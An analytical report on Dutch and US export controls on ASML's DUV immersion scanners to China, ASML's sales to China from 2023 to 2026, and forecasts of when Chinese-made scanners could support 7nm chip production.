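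The Dutch government has refused to license EUV exports to China since 2019. In *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar credits pressure from the first Trump administration for the refusal. ASML reported no EUV sales to China from 2022 to 2024. But the refusal didn't cover immersion scanners, and Chinese firms later bought the best ones ASML made, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

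In December 2020 BIS put SMIC on its Entity List, which names organisations that American suppliers can sell to only with a licence. BIS would normally refuse licences for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and decide all other applications case by case. Much chipmaking equipment works for several generations of chips, so this wording left SMIC a wide choice of equipment.

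The committee examined licensing records from two equipment makers for the years after the listing. BIS approved 110 of one company's 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates and denied 22. It approved 39 of the other company's 66 applications and denied five. The rest were still pending, or BIS had returned them without a decision. BIS approved 83% of the applications it decided for the first company and 89% for the second. The records don't identify the equipment, but the committee thinks it was very unlikely to have been the most advanced kind.

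In October 2022 the US moved from restricting individual companies to restricting a level of technology. BIS defines advanced chips as logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM memory at roughly 18 nm or below. It has since built up two sets of controls around these thresholds:

- **Country-wide controls** apply to more than three dozen types of equipment and components that only advanced production needs. Suppliers need a licence to sell them to any company in China.
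- **Fab-specific controls** apply to fabs that make advanced chips. They cover a much wider range of equipment and also restrict American support, including the servicing of machines already in the fab.

AEI considers immersion scanners the critical gap in the 2022 controls. ASML could still export them from the Netherlands, and Chinese buyers took 26% of the immersion scanners it sold that year.

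The US therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to act as well. According to AEI, the three countries reached an informal agreement in Washington in January 2023 to restrict lithography tools above certain performance thresholds. They have never published its details, but each later announced its own controls.

### The 1.50 nm threshold

The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 30 June 2023. It forbids companies to export certain chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without a licence. A scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer needs a licence if it meets both of these conditions:

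- The smallest feature it can print is 45 nm or less.
- Its maximum "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nm or less. This is the single-machine overlay.

The order calculates the smallest feature with a k1 of 0.25, which gives 35.7 nm for ASML's NXT scanners. For the best dry scanners, the result is:

0.25 × 193 / 0.93 = 51.9 nm

The resolution condition therefore excludes dry scanners, and the overlay condition determines which NXT models need a licence. The NXT:2000i, with an overlay of 1.4 nm, needs one. The NXT:1980Di has an overlay of 1.6 nm, which is larger by about the width of a silicon atom, so ASML could continue to sell it without a licence.

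Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* reported ASML's confirmation that it would need licences for the NXT:2000i and later models. This reading of the limits relies on the overlay ASML specifies for each model. ASML had reported an overlay of 1.2 nm when it shipped the first NXT:1980Di, so a threshold based on demonstrated performance could have covered that model too.

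The Dutch government had a reason to restrict models newer than the NXT:1980i. The House committee says that these models can work on 5nm chips and in some cases 3nm, though probably at reduced yields. ASML told the committee that making such chips would also require advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield would probably be too low to justify the cost. Neither assessment explains why the threshold should be exactly 1.50 nm, and the order gives no technical reason for it.

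The order also covers scanners that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, several types of deposition equipment, and the parts, software and technology for the listed machines. An exporter has to name the recipient and the end user, and customs can demand the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will use the machine for. According to the Staatscourant, the government wants to check these details in advance because advanced chips can contribute to weapons systems. The government expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that.

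The order doesn't mention China. The government's announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), calls it "country-neutral". But according to Bits&Chips, the industry expected the government to reject applications for Chinese customers.

### The import surge of 2023

The order took effect on 1 September 2023, two months after publication. Until then, ASML could ship even its newest immersion scanners to China without a Dutch licence.

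China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). July and August, the first two months of the third quarter, fell between the order's publication and its start date. China became ASML's largest market that quarter and accounted for 29% of its sales in 2023 as a whole.

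The House committee's data show the same rise in units:

| Share of ASML's unit sales going to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography systems, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The timing suggests that some buyers wanted delivery before the Dutch order took effect. But the order can't explain the whole surge. It didn't cover dry scanners, yet China's share of those rose in 2023 by about as much as its share of immersion scanners. Chinese fabs were evidently expanding production of older chips at the same time.

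### The US rule for advanced fabs, October 2023

In October 2023 the US imposed its own licence requirement on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the models that the Dutch order had left out. The requirement applied only to certain advanced fabs, such as SMIC South, where SMIC has its 7nm lines.

US law normally covers a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The new rule removed this minimum for the two scanner models when the buyer was an advanced logic fab, so any controlled American part brought the machine under US law. ASML's scanners contain such parts, including light sources from Cymer, a California company, as AEI points out. The rule exempted countries that put the same scanners on their own export control list, which the Netherlands had not yet done.

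Other Chinese fabs could still buy the NXT:1980i without a US or Dutch licence. According to the House committee, Chinese chipmakers nearly tripled their orders for the model between 2023 and 2024, while their orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. The buyers said they wanted the machines for older generations of chips. Part of the increase presumably came from fabs that could no longer get an NXT:2050i and bought the next best model.

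China's share of ASML's immersion unit sales reached 70% in 2024. AEI estimates from this figure that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners that year, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

### Why a ban on named fabs is easier to avoid

Under a country-wide ban, the exporter needs to know only which country a machine is going to. A ban on particular fabs also requires the exporter and the government to know who owns the buyer, what it makes, and whether the machine will stay at that fab. There are several ways around this kind of ban.

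The owner of an NXT:1980i scanner bought for a 28nm line can move it to a more advanced one, because the machine can print both 28nm and 7nm chips. Dean Ball told Congress in November 2025 that once the scanners are in China, firms stockpile them or divert them to more advanced production lines. The House committee says only that Chinese firms "could be diverting" the machines. Its sales data record who bought a scanner but not which production line it ended up on, so they can't show whether firms diverted any.

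Chinese firms can also buy through a company that the US has not yet listed. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei, were among the largest Chinese customers of all five equipment makers between 2022 and 2024. BIS put them on the Entity List only in December 2024. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM memory, is on a US list of Chinese military companies, but a company with the same ultimate owner is a customer of all five equipment makers and is not on any of the lists that the committee used.

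The committee found a possible example of such a shift in the sales of Lam Research, an American company that makes etching and deposition machines. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's revenue from companies on a US list at the time of sale fell by $900 million, while its revenue from all companies on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Lam may have moved sales from listed companies to others that were taking over the same role, though the committee doesn't allege that it broke any law.

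A drawback of banning all sales of the NXT:1980i to China is that the ban would also stop exports for making car and household appliance chips. BIS designed its country-wide list to avoid restricting production of older chips, so it applied controls on dual-purpose machines only to particular fabs.

### The Dutch extension of September 2024

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The amended order, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), adds a category for scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, and keeps the same resolution condition.

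The order took effect the day after it appeared in the Staatscourant, with no two-month gap this time, so buyers could not bring deliveries forward once they knew its contents. AEI writes that Chinese firms had a two-year window to stockpile before September 2024. That is roughly right for the NXT:1980i, counting from the US rules of October 2022, but the window for the NXT:2000i and newer models had closed a year earlier.

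Reinette Klever, the Dutch trade minister, said technological developments had increased the security risks of exporting these machines, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*. The change also brought Dutch rules into line with the US restrictions of 2023. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* reported that China's government said it was "dissatisfied" and accused the US of coercing other countries into tightening their controls.

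The extension triggered the exception in the US rule. ASML announced that, in line with the US regulation, it would need to apply for Dutch export licences. Tom's Hardware reported the change under the headline *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*.

The Dutch licence requirement for the NXT:1980i is broader than the US one it replaced, because it applies to every export outside the EU, whichever fab the scanner is going to. Its effect depends on which licences the government grants. In its announcement, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the government said it would assess applications case by case and that the measure was "not an export ban". More than a year later, Ball testified that the Dutch government still let certain Chinese firms buy the NXT:1980i to make older chips.

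The government expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. One licence can cover several machines, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the roughly 90 immersion scanners that AEI thinks Chinese firms bought in 2024. They also don't show how many sales the government expected to stop.

The extension also left out the older NXT:1965Ci, because ASML specifies its overlay as 2.5 nm, just above the limit of 2.40 nm. Wccftech concluded that licensing now covered ASML's whole immersion range, but it had taken the NXT:1980i to be the lowest model in that range. In April 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, about press reports that ASML planned to ship this older type of scanner to China by the end of the year. He called it a "major loophole" and asked Rubio to press the Dutch government to treat the NXT:1965i at least as strictly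 as the NXT:1980i.

### The US rules of December 2024

In December 2024 BIS expanded its controls on equipment made outside the US through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. This version can apply to any foreign-made chipmaking machine that contains a chip produced with American technology or software. Nearly every complex machine contains such a chip, so the House committee considers the legal basis strong enough to cover almost all equipment.

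However, BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. It had persuaded both governments to adopt country-wide controls of their own, and it let them regulate exports from their own countries. An NXT:1980i shipped from the Netherlands therefore remained under Dutch control. The rule still covered machines made in countries such as Korea, Malaysia and Israel, including those made there by subsidiaries of Dutch and Japanese companies.

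In the same package, BIS also restricted software that could help Chinese fabs adapt their DUV scanners for multipatterning, according to AEI. It added more companies to the Entity List, including SwaySure, Pengxinxu, SiEn and SiCarrier. SiCarrier is a Chinese toolmaker with the same state owner as SwaySure and Pengxinxu. AEI calls the measures meaningful but insufficient, because China already had the scanners and has a strong software industry.

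The committee's data for the first months of 2025 show that ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron sold less to listed companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The committee couldn't tell whether the drop would last or sales had only been delayed until later in the year.

The Dutch government revised its list of controlled equipment twice more in 2025. The first revision, published in Staatscourant (2025), took effect on 1 April and also gave the order a second legal basis in the Dutch law on strategic services. The government replaced the list again in November with *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025).

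### ASML's sales to China, 2023 to 2026

Each quarter, ASML reports its sales of new systems by region, excluding servicing and upgrades. The table combines figures from Caixin, Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* and a report by The Edge Singapore.

| Period | China's share of system sales |
|---|---|
| First quarter 2023 | 8% |
| Third quarter 2023 | 46% |
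| **Full year 2023** | **29%** |
| Third quarter 2024 | 47% |
| **Full year 2024** | **41%** |
| Second quarter 2025 | 27% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 42% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 36% |
| **Full year 2025** | **33%** |

The 36% that some reports give for 2024 is China's share of ASML's total revenue, including servicing and upgrades, so it isn't comparable with the 33% for 2025.

The drop from 41% to 33% makes the decline in Chinese purchases look larger than it was. ASML's worldwide system sales grew from €21.8 billion to €24.5 billion, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, so the sales to China were:

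2024: 0.41 × 21.8 = €8.9 billion

2025: 0.33 × 24.5 = €8.1 billion

Sales to China therefore fell by roughly a tenth. China's share fell faster because customers elsewhere bought more EUV scanners.

ASML sold 279 DUV machines in 2025, down from 374 in 2024, but its sales of immersion scanners didn't fall. AEI gives 129 immersion scanners for 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 131 for 2025, so sales of all other DUV scanners must have fallen from 245 to 148. ASML's revenue from immersion scanners rose by about €0.6 billion.

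In July 2025 ASML forecast that China would account for about 25% of its sales that year, but the share reached 42% in the third quarter. ASML's annual report says that the DUV business in China was "stronger than anticipated" and made up for slightly weak DUV sales elsewhere.

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October 2025 that he expected sales to China to "decline significantly" in 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026*, 2025). In January 2026 the company expected total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, with about 20% coming from China, which would be €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion.

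In July, ASML (2026) raised its forecast for total sales to between €43 billion and €45 billion. If China's share were still 20%, sales there, including servicing, would be €8.6 billion to €9 billion, compared with about €10.2 billion in 2024. China's share of total revenue could therefore fall from 36% to 20% while sales there fell by only 12% to 16% in euros. China's actual share may be lower, since much of the increase in ASML's forecast comes from demand for EUV scanners, which Chinese firms cannot buy.

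### What the House investigation found about the buyers

The House committee investigated ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research for 11 months. The five companies make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Their sales to China in 2024 were $38 billion, which was 39% of their combined revenue and 66% more than in 2022. The committee used the companies' own data, which it assumed were accurate, and didn't investigate whether any sales were illegal.

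State-owned companies accounted for all of the growth in the five equipment makers' sales to China from 2022 to 2024. The committee counts a company as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately holds at least 50.1% of it. The committee's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) reports that sales to these companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 (42% of the equipment makers' revenue from China) to $26.2 billion in 2024 (69%). Sales to all other customers in China fell from about $13 billion to about $12 billion.

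These figures cover every type of chipmaking equipment. The committee didn't publish a list of the companies that bought immersion scanners, so the state-owned share of those purchases is unknown. Its lists of major customers provide some indirect evidence. Five companies on US restriction lists were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every equipment maker from 2022 to 2024:

- **SMIC**'s company in Beijing.
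- **YMTC**, the country's largest maker of NAND flash memory.
- **SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn**, the three chipmakers that BIS listed in December 2024.

All five must have bought a lot from ASML, whose main product is lithography systems. But they could have bought dry scanners, immersion scanners or both.

A sixth company, Pengxinwei, is more relevant to AI chips. It concentrates on advanced logic chips and belongs to what the committee describes as Huawei's network of fabs. The US put it on the Entity List in December 2022. Even so, it was among the top 30 Chinese customers of the two non-American toolmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron, between 2022 and 2024, though not of the three American ones.

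ASML sold $2.98 billion worth of equipment and services in 2024 to companies that were on a US list at the time. That is about a quarter of its revenue from China. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion, and the three American firms together sold them $786 million. Some of the lists restrict investment rather than exports, so a sale to a listed company didn't necessarily require a licence. ASML and Tokyo Electron follow Dutch and Japanese law, respectively, for most of their exports.

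The committee concluded that controls on named companies can slow those companies but don't stop China as a whole from acquiring the machines. It recommended extending the country-wide ban to older immersion scanners, including the NXT:1980i. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would do this.

### Hoarding or a backlog of orders

The committee also said China "appears to be stockpiling" lithography equipment just below the level the controls cover. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling in October 2025, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*.

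Some equipment makers gave the committee another explanation for the surge. In 2021 and 2022 they had more orders than they could fill. When customers outside China cut their spending in 2023, the companies used the free capacity to ship overdue orders to Chinese customers. On this account, China's share rose partly because other customers bought less, and Chinese fabs had wanted the machines before the Dutch controls existed.

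The backlog explains why dry scanners surged along with immersion scanners in 2023, and how deliveries could rise so quickly after the Dutch export order appeared. New scanner orders usually take much longer than two months to fill. Chinese fabs also had ordinary uses for the machines, since they were gaining market share in older chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

The explanation is weaker for 2024 and 2025. Overdue orders from 2021 and 2022 would not have caused orders for the NXT:1980i to nearly triple between 2023 and 2024, unless the committee counted deliveries as orders. China's share of immersion scanners also rose by 25 percentage points in 2024, pulling ahead of its share of dry scanners, which rose by 12. General demand for older chips should have raised both by similar amounts. A backlog should also run out, but sales to China again exceeded ASML's forecast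 in 2025.

Buying ahead of further controls would explain these later figures better. By 2024 Chinese firms had seen the Netherlands block the NXT:2000i and the US restrict the NXT:1980i at advanced fabs, so they had good reason to expect a block on the NXT:1980i next. State-owned buyers could also afford to order machines before they needed them.

A chipmaker that planned to expand 28nm production would also have bought scanners early if it expected the rules to tighten. Early buying therefore doesn't show that the buyer intended to make AI chips. ASML's figures record when it sold a scanner but don't include whether it is now running, so they can't show how many are spare capacity.

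## China's own immersion scanners, 2025 and 2026

The longer Chinese firms take to build their own immersion scanners, the more the imported ones matter. If Chinese toolmakers could supply a hundred 7nm-capable scanners a year by 2030, China's chipmakers would have to rely on the 343 machines in the CTS estimate only until then. If that takes until the late 2030s, the number of imported machines, including any more the Dutch government licenses, will limit China's output of advanced chips for another decade. A Chinese company reportedly began producing immersion scanners in 2026, but only a handful, and nobody has published measurements of their performance.

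### Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment

China's oldest scanner maker is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-backed company founded in 2002. Low and colleagues describe its long series of disappointments. A state research programme assigned SMEE to build a dry scanner with 193 nm light, but the effort fell well short, and the government started a second programme in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE earned about $50 million from a scanner that used krypton fluoride (KrF) light, whose 248 nm wavelength prints coarser patterns, but discontinued it for lack of interest.

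In 2011 SMEE built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry 193 nm scanner for 90 nm-class chips. Chinese press reports relayed by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, say the SSA600 series is now in mass production. Low and colleagues describe its sales as negligible. Most of SMEE's customers have used its machines for packaging, the stage after the fab in which companies enclose and connect chips. Patterns are far coarser at this stage. In 2025 SMEE moved its packaging equipment business to a new company, AMIES, and concentrated on scanners for fabs.

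SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800, has been announced more than once without a machine appearing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough* reports that Zhangjiang Group, a state-backed SMEE shareholder, first announced a 28nm-class scanner in December 2023. Zhangjiang soon deleted its post. The rumours revived two years later, when SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a model with "800" in its name. That contract was for a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, six times what ASML allows between two NXT:1980Di machines.

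SMEE was more confident in its 2026 statements. In March, its staff told visitors to the SEMICON China trade show that its scanners were in mass production with double-digit sales growth, according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026*. In November, the company presented new scanners for fabs and claimed that more than 90% of their key components were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Both claims are about SMEE's scanners in general, including dry ones, so they aren't evidence that it makes immersion scanners in volume.

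### SMIC's test of a Yuliangsheng scanner

A younger company has apparently overtaken SMEE. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022. The report relied on two anonymous sources, according to *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025). Yuliangsheng is an offshoot of SiCarrier, the toolmaker that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. Low and colleagues describe SiCarrier as a Huawei spin-off, but Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* notes that Huawei denies any affiliation.

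Before the test, Chinese fabs had avoided domestic scanners. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". A fab that can use an ASML scanner gets better yields and more wafers from it, so it has no commercial reason to help a Chinese toolmaker find faults in its machines. Export controls gave SMIC a reason, and Huawei has helped to organise the work. Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein analyst quoted in The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, describes Huawei's role as project management and says a prototype achieves nothing until thousands of suppliers and customers act together.

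The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2008 model. The Yuliangsheng machine prints 28nm-class features in a single exposure, and SMIC wants to use it for 7nm-class chips through multipatterning. TrendForce reported at the time that the sources thought it might also make 5nm chips, at lower yields. They also said that a new DUV scanner typically needs at least a year of adjustments before it is stable enough for production. SMIC planned to use the machine on its production lines from 2027.

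If the comparison with the NXT:1950i is right, 7nm production will be difficult. ASML's machine had a single-machine overlay of 3 nm, above the 2.5 nm limit for a scanner in a 7nm process. The overlay error between layers printed on a Chinese scanner and layers printed on an ASML one would presumably be larger still. SMIC could still print 7nm patterns on such a machine, but more of the chips would fail.

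### The production report of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML's shares fell by as much as 8% that day.

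A day later, Potkin's Reuters report *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing one anonymous source. Company records show that two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital. It has no website and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The source said that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

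Later reports disagree about how many machines exist:

| Report | Company named | Scanners in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, 27 July | None | About 5 planned |
| DIGITIMES, 30 July | Aishengna | First 5 already delivered |
| Financial Times, September | Yuliangsheng | 12 planned by the end of the year |

The second entry, from DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), conflicts with Potkin's report two days earlier, in which the deliveries were still to come. The third is from TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), which summarizes the Financial Times article. The higher figure could mean that production is going better than planned, or that the newspaper's sources counted prototypes.

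The figures may describe the same machines, so they shouldn't be added. All About Industries suggests that Yuliangsheng develops the scanner and Aishengna manufactures it. SMEE also has a 28nm immersion scanner in the final stage of customer validation, according to an online post cited by TrendForce. This could be a separate machine or SMEE's share of the joint one.

By September, SMIC was testing the Yuliangsheng scanner and Huawei was running it on its own production lines. TrendForce's summary says that both were using it on simpler chips than the AI processors it is meant for, while engineers continued to refine it. Techzine's account of the same article says SMIC was already using multipatterning on it to make 7nm-level chips. Both accounts can be true if SMIC has made a few 7nm test wafers. SMIC has bought some of the scanners but still relies on ASML's for production. Neither SMIC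 nor Huawei has announced that a Chinese immersion scanner has passed its tests.

### Speed, overlay and foreign parts

The makers have disclosed neither throughput nor overlay and have not shown a machine in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The comparison with the NXT:1950i is therefore the best available guide to both, though it comes from a newspaper's sources, not measurements. Reliability is just as uncertain. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Liu (2026), in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, that building immersion scanners that run around the clock for a whole year is very difficult. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase similarly told investors that performance over thousands of wafer runs is what counts in volume manufacturing.

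Most of the scanners' parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers held back output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. The projection lens and the light source are the hardest parts to replace.

Yuliangsheng reportedly uses lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the newspaper's sources said that such lenses could come from China's second-hand market. That supply may be enough for prototypes, but it can't support a growing production line. If the lenses are taken from working ASML immersion scanners, China gains no additional scanners. Two investment funds linked to Huawei have invested in a possible replacement supplier, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which split off from a maker of optical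 crystals in 2022.

ASML's Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the light-source market. The leading Chinese developer is Beijing RSLaser, and accounts of its progress conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) describes a prototype for 90nm- and 65nm-class scanners, generations behind what immersion requires. The post cited by TrendForce says that SMEE's 28nm immersion scanner already uses a high-energy RSLaser source.

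Besides the scanner, a fab needs other imported equipment and materials. The machine that coats wafers with photoresist and develops them has to be synchronized with the scanner, and Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for these machines in 2022. Its Chinese rival Kingsemi has reached 28nm-class production and is working towards 14nm. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion scanners, and the chairman of one of them, Xuzhou B&C, thinks mass production of the most important advanced resists is five years away. A Chinese scanner would therefore protect a fab from a ban on ASML's machines but not from a Japanese ban on resist.

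### How much capacity the new scanners could add

ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025. Five machines would be equal to about 4% of that, 12 to 9% and 20 to 15%. If ASML expands as planned in 2027, Aishengna's 20 would be closer to 12% of ASML's output that year. Aishengna would still be ahead of Nikon, which sold 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next.

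The comparison with China's existing fleet is more relevant to AI chips. If the new scanners match the NXT:1950i's 175 wafers an hour, against 275 for the NXT:1980Di, the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 would have the capacity of:

25 × 175 / 275 = 16 NXT:1980Di scanners

That is 6% of the 270 NXT:1980i machines in the CTS estimate, before allowing for the extra downtime of a new design. At 20 immersion scanners a year, Aishengna would need 17 years to match the number China already has.

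But a Chinese scanner could help with AI chips without printing their finest layers. In SMIC's N+3 process, the wiring layers from M4 upwards need only a single exposure. If Chinese scanners took over layers like these, or the work on a 28nm line, SMIC could keep its ASML machines for the layers that need tighter overlay. CXMT could use Chinese scanners too, since its newest memory depends on immersion multipatterning. Chinese scanners could therefore start helping years before they can handle a whole 7nm chip.

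Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has required fabs adding capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese makers. Tom's Hardware expects the rule to guarantee customers for the new scanners, but fabs could meet it by buying etching, deposition and cleaning machines instead. Chinese firms supply more than 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs buy, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging.

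### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In June 2026, a month before the production report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed public estimate of when China will catch up. Low and colleagues wrote it with the publication The Substrate. They forecast when Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7nm production, and Chinese EUV scanners capable of 5nm production, will enter large-scale commercial use. They chose commercial use as the test because a prototype can exist for many years before fabs can rely on it. ASML's EUV machines, for example, could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

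They start with base rates, which are simple estimates based on how long similar efforts took in the past. Their only example is ASML, whose history they use in two ways.

The industry-level method measures how long the world's chip industry took to go from its first steps in a technology to commercial production, and adds that time to the start of China's effort. The first DUV machine of any kind appeared in 1988, and TSMC began 7nm production with immersion scanners 30 years later, in 2018. SMEE started in 2002, so this gives 2032. Another version counts from the first KrF scanners. ASML shipped its first in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7nm production, and SMEE's first came in 2011, which gives 2038.

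The product-level method is to match China's best machine to an old ASML model and assume the same rate of progress from there. Low and colleagues judge that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype is similar to ASML's scanners of 2007. ASML took eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC started 7nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would have an equivalent scanner in 2033 and start 7nm production with it in 2036.

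| Method | 7nm-capable immersion scanners | 5nm-capable EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Industry level | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Product level | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

Both midpoints for immersion are close to 2035. The 2038 date that a Tom's Hardware headline gave for the first viable Chinese scanner is the latest in the range.

In December 2025, Reuters reported on an EUV prototype built in a Shenzhen laboratory, partly from components of older ASML machines. It produces EUV light but has not made any chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TrendForce.

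Low and colleagues also list reasons the dates could move, without quantifying them. Several point to faster progress. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, so they can skip those that failed. They can take apart the ASML scanners they already own, hire former ASML staff and use stolen designs. The third phase of China's main chip investment fund has about $48 billion to spend, and lithography is one of its stated targets. AI could also speed up work on software, simulations and the analysis of experiments. Low and colleagues consider the size of this effect one of the largest uncertainties in the forecast.

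There are other reasons to expect slower progress. ASML developed its machines with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, leading chipmakers that could tell whether a fault came from the scanner or from another step. SMIC and CXMT have less experience, and low yields leave them with fewer good test wafers. One weak component can also delay the whole machine, and many of China's suppliers grew out of university research, whereas ASML's were already world leaders in optics and lasers before they began work on EUV.

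The base rates also have problems. TSMC began 7nm production in 2018, three years after a suitable scanner went on sale, because that was when its customers were ready. China already has customers waiting, so it may not need those three years. On the other hand, ASML was selling immersion scanners for volume production in 2007, while Yuliangsheng had only a few prototypes in 2025. Treating the two as equal because they print similar features probably overrates the Chinese machine.

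### Whether the July news overtook the forecast

The production report and the forecast are about different achievements. The Information reported that a company had begun to build 28nm-class scanners in small numbers. Low and colleagues had forecast when fabs would use Chinese scanners for 7nm chips on a large scale, and they already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless presented the report as an embarrassment for the forecast, which was "barely a month old".

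By the product-level method, the news is a reason to expect success one or two years earlier, provided that the machines are as good as ASML's NXT:1950i, which began shipping in 2009. Low and colleagues expected Yuliangsheng's 2027 model to resemble that scanner. If Aishengna's 2026 scanners have already reached the NXT:1950i's level, China is a year ahead of that forecast, and the range moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035. If the prototype that SMIC tested in 2025 had already reached it, as the Financial Times's comparison implies, the range becomes 2031–2034.

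Low and colleagues had also said in advance what would change their minds, advising readers to pay little attention to announcements and to watch whether Chinese fabs used the machines on real wafers. The tests at SMIC and Huawei are a first step toward that. Regular production of chips for sale would be much stronger evidence, as would deliveries close to the 20 scanners planned for 2027.

### Earlier and later estimates

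Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners and pre-commercial EUV scanners by 2030. This is closer to the AI Futures Project's forecast than it looks, because China could build a few scanners entirely from its own parts in 2030 and still need several years to make them in large numbers and get good 7nm yields from them.

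The Chinese industry's own goals fit that reading. A group of Chinese academics and executives, including some from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC, proposed targets for the national plan that runs to 2030: a secure domestic supply chain for 28nm chips, stable production at 14nm, and only a trial run of a fully domestic 7nm line. Low and colleagues calculate that meeting these targets would lead to large-scale 7nm use in the early 2030s.

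ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Taken as a forecast, that means China would catch up between 2034 and 2039, but it could take more or less time, and ASML has an interest in seeming hard to catch. Even if the optimistic dates are right, Chinese fabs will depend on imported scanners for nearly all their 7nm production until at least 2030.

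## The October 2026 count of 343 tools, checked

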